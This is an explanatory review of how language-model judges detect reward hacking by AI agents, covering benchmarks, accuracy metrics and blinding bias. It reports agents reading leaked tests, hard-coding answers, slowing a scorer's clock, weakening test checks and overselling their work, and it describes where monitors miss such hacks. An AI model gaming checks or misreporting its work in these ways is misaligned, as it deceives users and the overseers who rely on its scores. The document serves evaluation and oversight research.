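# Language models as judges of reward hacking, and how extra information biases their verdicts

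## Reward hacking and why language models are used to grade it

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how the scoring works, without doing what the task's designer wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. Researchers now apply the term to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, writing files and running commands. An agent receives no reward for its score during a test, but *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, still uses the term because METR takes cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded.

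In a simple example of reward hacking, an agent must write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. The scorer runs the program on ten maps whose answers are stored in a file. If the agent finds the file, it can write a program that recognises each map and prints the stored answer. This program scores ten out of ten but doesn't work on any other map, and anyone who reads the code can see that it doesn't solve the task.

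Reasonable graders can disagree about other cases. In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often assumed that the answers to a set of contest problems were available and wrote code to read them, though no answers were there. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit seemed to come from training, but conceded that trying to read answers that do not exist may not be cheating. A grader looking for an unearned score would not flag these runs, nor would one applying the definition above literally, but a grader looking for attempts would. Whoever sets up a grader has to settle such questions beforehand and write the decision into its instructions.

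### What a judge reads and returns

A judge is a language model prompted to classify or score another system's output. To detect reward hacking, it usually reads a transcript, which records the task, the agent's messages and reasoning, its commands, and their results from one run. The prompt also includes a definition of reward hacking and often a rubric, which is a written procedure for reaching the verdict.

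*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark for comparing judges. Every judge got the same prompt, followed by the run's messages and tool calls in their original order. It returned written reasoning and a suspicion score, which is the probability from 0 to 100 that the run was a hack. The paper used a threshold of 50 to turn this score into a yes or no. The judges did not see which dataset a run came from or how it was labeled. Withholding information that could bias a verdict is called blinding.

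METR's 2025 monitor was cruder. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a short prompt to point out the steps where the agent had cheated and estimate how likely it was that the cheating was intentional.

The research organisation Transluce published some of the more elaborate rubrics in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents. The rubrics cover two behaviours related to reward hacking. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion" means that the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. For monitor evasion, the judge works through four steps in order. It looks for any check on the agent's work, such as a test suite or a required review, then determines whether the check applied to the task, whether the agent weakened it, and whether the user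 knowingly allowed that. The rubric then gives worked examples. The judge writes its reasoning first and then fills in three yes/no fields: whether the behaviour occurred, whether that was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A tough call is one where repeated judgements would split about evenly between yes and no.

The researchers developed the rubrics over several rounds. A language model drafted them from a loose description and annotated transcripts. The researchers then rewrote the drafts, ran them on 100 random sessions and checked the severe verdicts by hand. A second model argued for innocence in every case flagged as severe, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again.

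### Other ways to catch a hack

A simple mechanical check can catch some reward hacks without a language model judge. The oldest such check is to hold back some of the tests, because an agent that has memorised the visible answers will fail on cases it has never seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming problems that are easy to cheat on, hid 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. This produced errors in both directions. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or overlooked an unusual input, while three programs that relied on an incomplete shortcut passed every test, including the hidden ones, because none of the test cases exposed the gap. Some agents also hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so a researcher who examines only successful runs will miss these attempts.

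Watching the test files for changes takes even fewer resources, but it catches only tampering and raises false alarms. In several cases, Google's Gemini agent deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

Another way to find reward hacking is to inspect runs with unusually high scores, as METR did on one of its task suites. This works only where scores have no ceiling and only for hacks that succeed. METR compared this method with its language-model monitor on a set of runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor found two others, and the score check found one other. Five known cases is a very small sample, but neither method found them all, and METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

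The most rigorous mechanical way to detect reward hacking is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) took 89 tasks from an established benchmark of command-line work and added to each a folder with the reference solution and the tests, as though someone had leaked them. Software inside the environment logs every access to the planted files, so no judge is needed to count the hacks. Five agents attempted all the tasks under five different prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs. With no warning in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced that to 15.9%, and an instruction to leave solution and test files alone reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning,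 and 16.3% after an explicit ban.

Roth and colleagues call the method sound but not complete. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but the method misses any agent that cheats in another way, so its rates are lower bounds. The rates also depend heavily on the trap. Four of the same models hacked 78–100% of the tasks on a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, and at most 2% on *EvilGenie*.

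A deterministic check is "sound" only in a qualified sense. It establishes whether the agent opened the file, but the designer decides before the run whether opening it counts as cheating. The note in the planted folder is supposed to signal that agents should keep out, yet the text that Roth and colleagues print only describes the contents. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, and the log still records this as a hack.

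Researchers most often treat human review as the standard against which they measure other methods, though METR found that its difficulty varies. A hack is easy to recognise when the agent describes its own strategy; otherwise the reviewer may have to know the task well and read the code closely. Human review is also slow. METR (2025) collected 10,919 transcripts for its MALT dataset, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand.

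### Why judges, despite their errors

The most obvious reason to use language models as judges is that there are too many transcripts for people to read. A person spending ten minutes on each session would need more than 1,400 hours to read what Transluce's judge read, and long agent transcripts take longer. Reading only a small sample could miss rare behaviour entirely. In the public part of Transluce's data, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

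Hacks also take too many forms for a list of mechanical checks to catch. Quan and colleagues sort them into six categories, from padding a text with whatever the scorer rewards to rewriting the code that computes the score. In one of their examples, a recommendation letter is scored partly on its number of positive words, so the writer fills it with superlatives. Monitoring file changes, running hidden tests and setting traps would not detect this.

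Then there is the matter of intent and permission, which I would not know how to reduce to a rule on file accesses.

Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion distinguishes an agent that repairs a broken test by adding a missing required field from one that games the test by deleting the assertion that failed. A program that detects edits to test files would flag both. Similarly, skipping a check is acceptable if the user asked for it but a violation if the user never knew, and the evidence for either is in the ordinary language of the conversation.

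Language-model judges also have limitations. Transluce found that lies of omission were hard to catch, because the judge has to go through the whole transcript to establish that something never happened. The transcript may also lack information the judge needs, such as the rest of the codebase. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, adds that a judge that reads one run at a time misses failures that become visible only across many runs. Finally, a rate measured by a judge may not hold beyond the sessions it graded. Almost half of Transluce's severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single user, whose sessions had unusually explicit review rules.

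### What depends on the verdict

Published measurements of AI capabilities depend on these classifications. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

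In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some runs, the model had extracted information about hidden tests or hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Scoring such runs as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

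The spread comes from how METR treated the runs it had flagged, but it also gives an idea of how much detection matters. If METR had missed all of those cheats, its usual rule would have produced the estimate of over 270 hours. Wrongly flagging a legitimate success lowers the estimate.

METR's June post defines cheating but doesn't describe how METR found the cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's general procedure. An evaluation has about 1,000 runs, six for each task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. If METR followed this procedure for GPT-5.6 Sol, human reviewers rather than a language model made the final decision on each flagged run, but they checked only flagged runs, so any unflagged hack kept its score.

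### How to measure a judge's accuracy

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which come from people, a fixed rule or another model. Suppose that 100 runs contain 20 hacks and a judge produces the following verdicts.

| | Labelled a hack | Labelled legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags the run | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge clears the run | 4 | 72 | 76 |
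| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In the table, the judge flags 16 of the 20 real hacks, a true-positive rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 legitimate runs, a false-positive rate of 10%. A third of its flags are therefore wrong, and that share would be higher if hacks were rarer. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it found hacks in 0.7% of runs on one large suite. Among 1,000 such runs, the same judge would flag five or six of the seven hacks and about 99 legitimate runs. METR's early detection methods had a very high false-positive rate, and it used them only to pick out runs for people to read.

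If the judge returns a suspicion score, both rates change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more legitimate runs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate run, with ties counting half. The runs in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the hack has the higher score in 1,440 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A judge with a fairly high AUROC can still do badly at a particular threshold. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, the small model GPT-5 Nano reached 0.817 but flagged 35.3% of legitimate runs at the shared threshold because its scores were high overall.

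Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In the table the judge and the labels agree on 88 runs. A judge that flagged 24% of runs at random would agree with labels that mark 20% as hacks in 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6% of cases. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

(0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65

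A judge that cleared every run would agree with the labels 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable two judges appear. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test with optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On one kind of task they still agreed on 86.4%, but kappa fell to 0.52. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed by chance on about 72% of those runs, compared with 50% overall. The judges disagreed partly because they applied different thresholds for what counts as noise in a result.

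## What blinding a judge is meant to prevent

Blinding is best established in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, defines it as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people in the trial who might be influenced by it. Researchers can blind patients, doctors, analysts, and the assessors who decide whether a patient recovered. A language model that grades transcripts for reward hacking has the same role as these assessors.

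The word "blind" is vague on its own. A survey of 200 trials described as double-blind found 18 combinations of blinded groups. The word is also vague when applied to judges, because a judge that doesn't know the agent's name may still see its score. Researchers who call a judge blind need to state what they withheld.

### Evidence and cues

A judge that sees only the agent's commands will make avoidable mistakes, because some of the other information about a run bears on the verdict. Information is evidence if a careful grader would need it to apply the definition of reward hacking correctly, and a cue if it could change the judge's verdict but doesn't affect which verdict is correct. An item is a cue if the correct verdict would stay the same when only that item changed and the agent's task and actions did not.

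The run's own reference label is the clearest example of a cue, because a judge that sees it can give the right answer without examining what the agent did. Other data can also reveal the label. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors that look for the point in training at which a model starts to exploit its scorer. The detectors don't see the reference labels or the indicators the researchers used to build them. They also don't see the unbiased score, since a gap between it and the training score would reveal the exploit. Labelled examples from other runs are harmless by comparison, because they only help the judge apply the rubric.

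Another grader's bare verdict is also a cue. If the grader adds that a certain command overwrote the test file, that is evidence, because the judge can check that command. A bare verdict is still somewhat informative, since a judge that follows a reliable grader will usually be right. This may justify showing the verdict to whoever makes the final decision, but not to a second grader whose job is to check the first.

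The rubric determines whether a run's score is evidence. If reward hacking requires an unearned high score, the judge has to know whether the exploit raised the score. A gap between visible and hidden test results is also evidence. If the rubric counts attempts as hacking, the score adds little, and a judge might read a perfect score as a sign of either competence or cheating.

Agents often get different instructions in different experimental conditions, and the wording can be evidence. For example, opening a solutions folder after an explicit ban is different from opening it without any warning. But the researchers' name for the condition, such as "hack-eliciting prompt", is a cue, because it describes what they expected to happen.

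The same information can both help a judge and bias it. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), language models rated written descriptions of short animations of moving triangles. The raters were not told which system had written a description, but they were given the type of animation and its plot, for example that a large triangle coaxes a small one out of a box. A rater needs the plot to tell whether the description is accurate. But being told that an animation is supposed to show intentions could also lead a rater to rate a vague description higher.

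The agent model's name is usually a cue, though it does bear on how likely the model is to have hacked. In Roth and colleagues' runs without a warning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone deciding which transcripts to read first could reasonably use this difference. But if the purpose is to measure how often each model hacks, a judge that relies on a model's reputation will partly reproduce it in the results.

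Researchers can also withhold too much. *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies* describes "a kind of over blinding" in a study of a genetic test that traces a tumour to the organ where it began. The investigators interpreting the test did not know the patient's sex or the tumour's appearance under the microscope, which a clinician would normally know. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) withholds only some information from its judges of reward hacking. They read a general description of how the scorer works in each environment, which does not reveal the specific hack.

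### How a cue distorts a measured rate

Suppose that a share p of all runs are hacks. The judge flags some of these, at its true-positive rate (TPR), and some of the legitimate runs, at its false-positive rate (FPR). The hack rate it measures is therefore:

measured rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. A judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 tends to overstate true rates below 20% and understate those above it.

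Suppose an experiment has two arms of 1,000 runs each, and agents hack in 10% of the runs in both. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are only illustrations. If the judge has the error rates above in both arms, it measures a hacking rate of 12.5% in each. That is too high, but the comparison correctly shows no difference. Now suppose the judge sees that one arm is labeled as having a prompt that encourages hacking. The label makes the judge more suspicious, and its rates in that arm rise to 0.90 and 0.10.

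| | Hacks flagged, of 100 | Legitimate runs flagged, of 900 | Measured rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arm without a visible label | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| Arm with a visible label | 90 | 90 | 18.0% |

The label has created a false difference of 5.5 percentage points. With the label, the judge catches ten more hacks but raises 45 more false alarms. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 93.5% to 90%, so a researcher who checks overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. A cue can also reverse a ranking. If the true rate in the unlabelled arm were 12%, the judge would measure 14%, and the labelled arm would still look worse despite having the lower true rate.

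Equal error rates still shrink a real difference between conditions, multiplying it by TPR − FPR. Here that is 0.75, so true rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 12.5% and 20%. But as long as the judge is better than chance, equal error rates cannot create or reverse a difference, which is the main reason to hide the experimental condition from the judge.

Researchers can try to correct the measured rate by solving the formula for p:

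p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 10% for both arms if the researchers know the judge's error rates in each. If they estimate those rates in the unlabelled arm and apply them to both, the corrected rate for the labelled arm is 0.13 / 0.75 = 17.3%, and the false difference grows from 5.5 to 7.3 points. Fiedler warns against doing this. In his simulation, the judge's TPR − FPR was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's, and the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. In a case study on biology questions, a correction of this kind put two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

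*Blinding in Clinical Trials* claims that no analytical technique can reliably correct for bias once it has entered a trial. Bias is easier to deal with when the judge is a language model, because while a doctor can't forget which treatment a patient received, researchers can delete the label and have the model grade the same transcript again.

### How a visible verdict inflates agreement

Researchers often treat agreement between two graders as a sign that both are reliable, but that inference depends on the graders working independently. Suppose two graders are each right on 90% of runs and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of runs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose the second grader sees the first one's verdict and adopts it in a random half of their disagreements. Out of 1,000 runs, the verdicts change as follows.

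| | Independent graders | Second grader sees the first verdict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first right | 90 | 45 |
| Only the second right | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Agreement | 82% | 91% |

The second grader changes 45 verdicts from wrong to right (helpful flips) and 45 from right to wrong (harmful flips), so its accuracy stays at 90%. Cohen's kappa doesn't correct for the copying, because it subtracts only the agreement expected by chance. If half the runs are hacks and the graders err equally often on hacks and legitimate runs, the copying raises kappa from 0.64 to 0.82.

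The bottom of the table matters most for anyone who uses disagreements to decide which runs to review. Independent graders disagree on 180 of the 190 runs where at least one verdict is wrong. After the copying, there are 145 such runs, and the graders agree on 55 of them, so a review of disagreements would miss those 55. The copying rate of one half is arbitrary, and if the first grader were the more accurate one, copying would improve the second grader's verdicts. The agreement would still be a misleading measure of how well the second grader does alone.

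### Why a judge must not see the labels that test it

The same reasoning applies when the visible verdict is the reference label. Suppose that a judge working alone matches the labels on 70% of runs. If it sees the labels and changes its verdict to match them in half of the remaining cases, it scores 85%. A larger test set would estimate the 85% more precisely but wouldn't remove the inflation. When researchers then use the judge on new runs, it has no labels to copy, so its accuracy drops back to 70%. The test also hides mistakes in the labels, because a judge that copies a wrong label gets credit for a correct answer.

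Medical researchers know this problem from studies of diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* praises a study of bladder tumours in which two radiologists read computer-generated images of the bladder without knowing what a conventional examination had found. That examination was the reference standard, so knowing its result could have influenced their readings.

Information can also leak in the other direction, when a test result helps determine the reference label. This is called incorporation bias. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In ten of them, a rival test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard. A reward-hacking benchmark would have the same flaw if its human labellers read the judge's verdicts before writing their own.

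Hiding the test result from the people who set the labels has a drawback too, as *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* explains. No single test settles whether a patient has Crohn's disease, so a panel of experts decides. If the panel sees the scans under evaluation, the scans may look more accurate than they are, but without them the panel may get the diagnosis wrong. One solution is for the panel to form an opinion first, then look at the scans and make a final decision. *METRIC* describes this as impractical for a study of its size.

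### What unblinded assessment did in clinical trials

The best-known estimate of bias from unblinded human assessors comes from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012). Its main analysis covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Most of the outcomes were subjective.

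For each trial they calculated two odds ratios, one from blinded assessors and one from unblinded assessors. The odds ratio is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. They divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, and the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). On average, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 according to blinded assessors would have one of about 0.51 according to unblinded assessors.

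Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated group and 18% fewer in the control group. This is the same mechanism as in the two-arm example, where a label changed the error rates in one arm more than in the other. In the 12 trials with the relevant data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3%, would have been enough to remove the bias.

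The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average as a correction factor. Every trial also had at least one possible confounder, such as a difference in profession between the blinded and unblinded assessors.

Later work suggests a smaller effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three reviews that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in total, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). Comparisons between blinded trials and separate unblinded trials are less consistent. The same paper found a ratio of 0.82 across 12 such studies, but the only one with an adjusted estimate gave 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and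 found essentially no effect, with a ratio of 1.01.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* notes that comparisons between trials risk confounding, because the trials may differ in more than their blinding. The within-trial results are therefore more convincing, though they are better evidence for the direction of the bias in subjective outcomes than for its size.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that blinding assessors is unlikely to matter for objective outcomes such as death. Checking a log to see whether an agent opened a file is almost as objective, but judging whether the agent meant to cheat is much more like rating a patient's pain. The numerical estimates from medicine can't be applied to language models, though. A doctor may hope that a treatment works, but researchers have to measure separately whether a label sways a model, and by how much.

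### Errors that blinding does not remove

A bad rubric produces bad verdicts whether or not the judge is blind. If the rubric counts every edit to a test file as a hack, the judge will flag an agent that repaired a broken test. Independent reference labels don't solve this if they follow the same definition. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of systems that detect a dental disease, distinguishes between whether a label is independent, whether it is accurate, and whether it describes the right thing. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a suitable label for a system meant to find dark areas on X-rays, but not for one meant to detect the disease. Likewise, labels for attempted cheating can validate a judge that detects attempts, but not one that detects unearned scores.

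Missing evidence is another problem, and careless blinding can make it worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what judges saw on seven benchmarks of generated text. What the judges saw mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. They also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to respect. On question answering and instruction following, the revised answers were worse than the originals. A researcher who deletes the agent's instructions to hide the experimental condition could cause a similar failure, because the deleted text may contain the rule that the agent broke.

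Blinding also doesn't prevent judges from independently making the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among judges helped less than expected because the judges' errors were correlated. For *BAITBENCH*, researchers collected 31 human labels from blinded annotators, mostly for difficult runs. In 23 of these cases, the two judges agreed with each other and the human label was clear, but the judges' verdict matched the label in only 18. Because the sample favored hard cases, this result doesn't estimate overall accuracy, but it does show that two judges can agree with each other and disagree with a person.

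Finally, a judge's error rates can differ between models because of what the models write. On the biology questions in Fiedler's case study, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. One model's mistakes may be harder to spot, in which case hiding its name would not help. Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model to detect such a gap.

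## How judges compare with labelled cases and with each other

Published accuracy figures for judges vary widely, depending on what the judge reads, how the hacks came about and who labelled the runs. Judges have done best on short programs, where a few lines of code usually reveal the hack.

### Short programs

For *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard contest problems to three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. A judge then read each problem and the agent's final program, but not the tests or the agent's steps. It classified the program as a reward hack, a legitimate attempt or a "heuristic", meaning a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as printing 0 for every large input.

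The researchers reviewed 27 cases by hand. These were all the programs that any judge or mechanical check had flagged as a possible hack, plus those that GPT-5 called heuristics although they passed every test. They used the reviews to score seven judges on the 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks.

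Those four appear to be the only hacks on clearly specified problems. The paper gives a total of 12, though its breakdown by agent adds up to 11. The other seven were on nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. A perfect record on four hacks is weak evidence, because a judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four one time in sixteen.

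On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two programs. In both misses, the agent had written incorrect code to satisfy a faulty test, which probably looked like an honest mistake to a judge that couldn't see the test.

The mechanical checks did worse. Hidden tests flagged seven of the three agents' 14 hacks, but also three heuristic solutions and four legitimate attempts. Monitoring the test files produced six alarms, all for Gemini. Five were triggered by harmless deletions and the sixth by an edit that removed a time limit. The researchers counted that edit as a hack even though the submitted program was correct.

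Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the programs that nothing had flagged. Their report that GPT-5 had no known misses on clear problems therefore means that no other method found a hack that GPT-5 had cleared. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly warns that its own search for cheating in agent transcripts may have missed cases, although people confirmed every successful case that NIST reported.

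Contest programs may also be unusually easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges to be much less accurate on tasks from larger codebases.

### Long agent transcripts

METR built its MALT dataset to test judges on longer work, mostly software and research tasks. The dataset includes 103 runs in which a model hacked without being told to. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and a person reviewed each one. Human reviewers judged another 1,014 runs benign.

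METR's judges read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated before every piece, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best judge, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96. It caught 87% of the hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of benign runs. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few hacks, and the range for the AUROC of OpenAI's o4-mini was 0.79 to 0.89.

The 0.96 figure applies to telling hacks from entirely benign runs. METR left out runs with other problems, such as an agent giving up early, and treated telling those from hacks as a separate, harder test.

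Some of the missed hacks were obvious to a person. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster replaced the scorer's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, and called this a "performance trick" in a comment. o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found, by other means, a few obvious hacks that its judges had failed to flag.

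METR presumes that another 8,229 runs in MALT are benign, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 runs, almost five times the number of known natural hacks, though many may involve behaviour other than reward hacking. If all of them were hacks, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on these runs. METR therefore reported its judges' accuracy only on runs that people had reviewed.

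### What a pooled score hides

Quan and colleagues compared six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets in *RH-Detect*. Each example is a task prompt with one response, which may be a short text or a whole agent run. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain agent runs with many steps. TRACE is a set of coding runs with simulated tools and human-verified labels.

| Judge | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per dataset | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
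|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 0.938 | not tested on MALT | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The provider withdrew Grok before the researchers could test it on MALT. Of the judges tested on every dataset, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. At the shared threshold, the share of hacks they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower on those two datasets.

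The pooled AUROC barely reflects this drop because it pairs examples across all six datasets, and only about 3.5% of the pairs have both examples from MALT or TRACE. Most pairs are of short responses, which the strong judges handle well.

Pooling datasets can also raise a judge's AUROC if the judge merely recognises which dataset a run came from. Suppose dataset A has 90 hacks and 10 legitimate runs, dataset B has 10 hacks and 90 legitimate runs, and a judge scores every run in A at 80 and every run in B at 20. Within each dataset, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Pooling the datasets gives 10,000 pairs of one hack and one legitimate run, of which 8,100 are in the right order, 1,800 are tied and 100 are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

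About half the runs in each dataset in this comparison are hacks, so no judge could gain much from recognising which dataset a run came from. GPT-5 Nano did worse on the pooled datasets than it did on average within them. This can happen when a judge ranks runs reasonably well within each dataset but generally gives higher scores in some datasets than in others.

Quan and colleagues conclude that judges most need to improve on multi-step tool use, though they caution that the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling. In their results by type of hack, the "deception" category consists entirely of MALT runs (407 of the 419 in the comparison), and Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 90.9% of them. Its accuracy on the remaining runs, almost all from TRACE, must have been about 72%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from TRACE, and multi-step tool use alone can't explain it. The comparison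 also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which removed about a quarter of the MALT runs.

### Staged and natural hacks

About 85% of the examples in Quan and colleagues' comparison come from datasets whose makers prompted a model to produce the behaviour. The MALT examples are also mostly staged, since nearly all are either runs in which METR told a model to sabotage its task or matched benign runs. Sabotage isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because it typically lowers the model's score.

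High accuracy on such examples may not carry over to hacks that agents commit on their own. A model that is told to cheat may do so more openly than one that is trying to get a high score, and METR found that its own prompted examples were often obvious. A judge can also separate hacks from legitimate examples without understanding what a hack is, if the legitimate examples come from other tasks or have a different style. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

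Their training experiments suggest how much a detector can learn from a dataset's peculiarities. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer yes or no. After training on examples from all six datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from the same datasets. When they tested on a dataset left out of training, the AUROC averaged 0.895, and on one dataset the trained model did worse than the untrained one (0.729 against 0.869). A version trained only on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking scored 0.999 on that format but 0.492, about chance, on the open-ended examples.

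A judge not trained on these datasets has less opportunity to exploit such patterns, so the loss should be smaller. Natural hacks aren't always hard to detect either, since GPT-5 scored 0.96 on MALT. A better test would also include legitimate runs that look suspicious. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, 2026) provides some, in which agents were told to attack the scorer but solved the task properly. However, Quan and colleagues added that dataset too late to test any judges on it.

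### When hacks are rare

The mix of runs in a benchmark also affects how useful a judge appears. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* contains 1,000 agent runs on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. In 469 runs, the cheating was at the level of the harness (the software that runs the agent), which had leaked information to the agent. In another 373, the agent itself hacked the task. Four runs are refusals, and only 154 are clean.

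Terminal-Bench makes a similar distinction for its public leaderboard. A submission counts as cheating if the person submitting the agent alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information, and as reward hacking if the agent finds a loophole itself, most often by looking up solutions on the internet.

Harbor reports results for one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on 995 of the runs. The judge found 466 of 467 harness-level cases with no false alarms. Among the 528 runs without a harness leak, it caught 366 of 370 hacks and wrongly flagged two of the 158 legitimate runs. That is a false-positive rate of 1.3%, but with so few legitimate runs the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. Harbor's description doesn't cover how the runs were labelled, so it is unclear whether these figures measure accuracy or agreement with another model.

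More than four in five runs in this benchmark involve cheating. In ordinary use, hacks are much rarer: on *EvilGenie*'s clearly specified problems, Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code in 2.1%. The share of flagged runs that really are hacks depends on this base rate:

share of flags that are hacks = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

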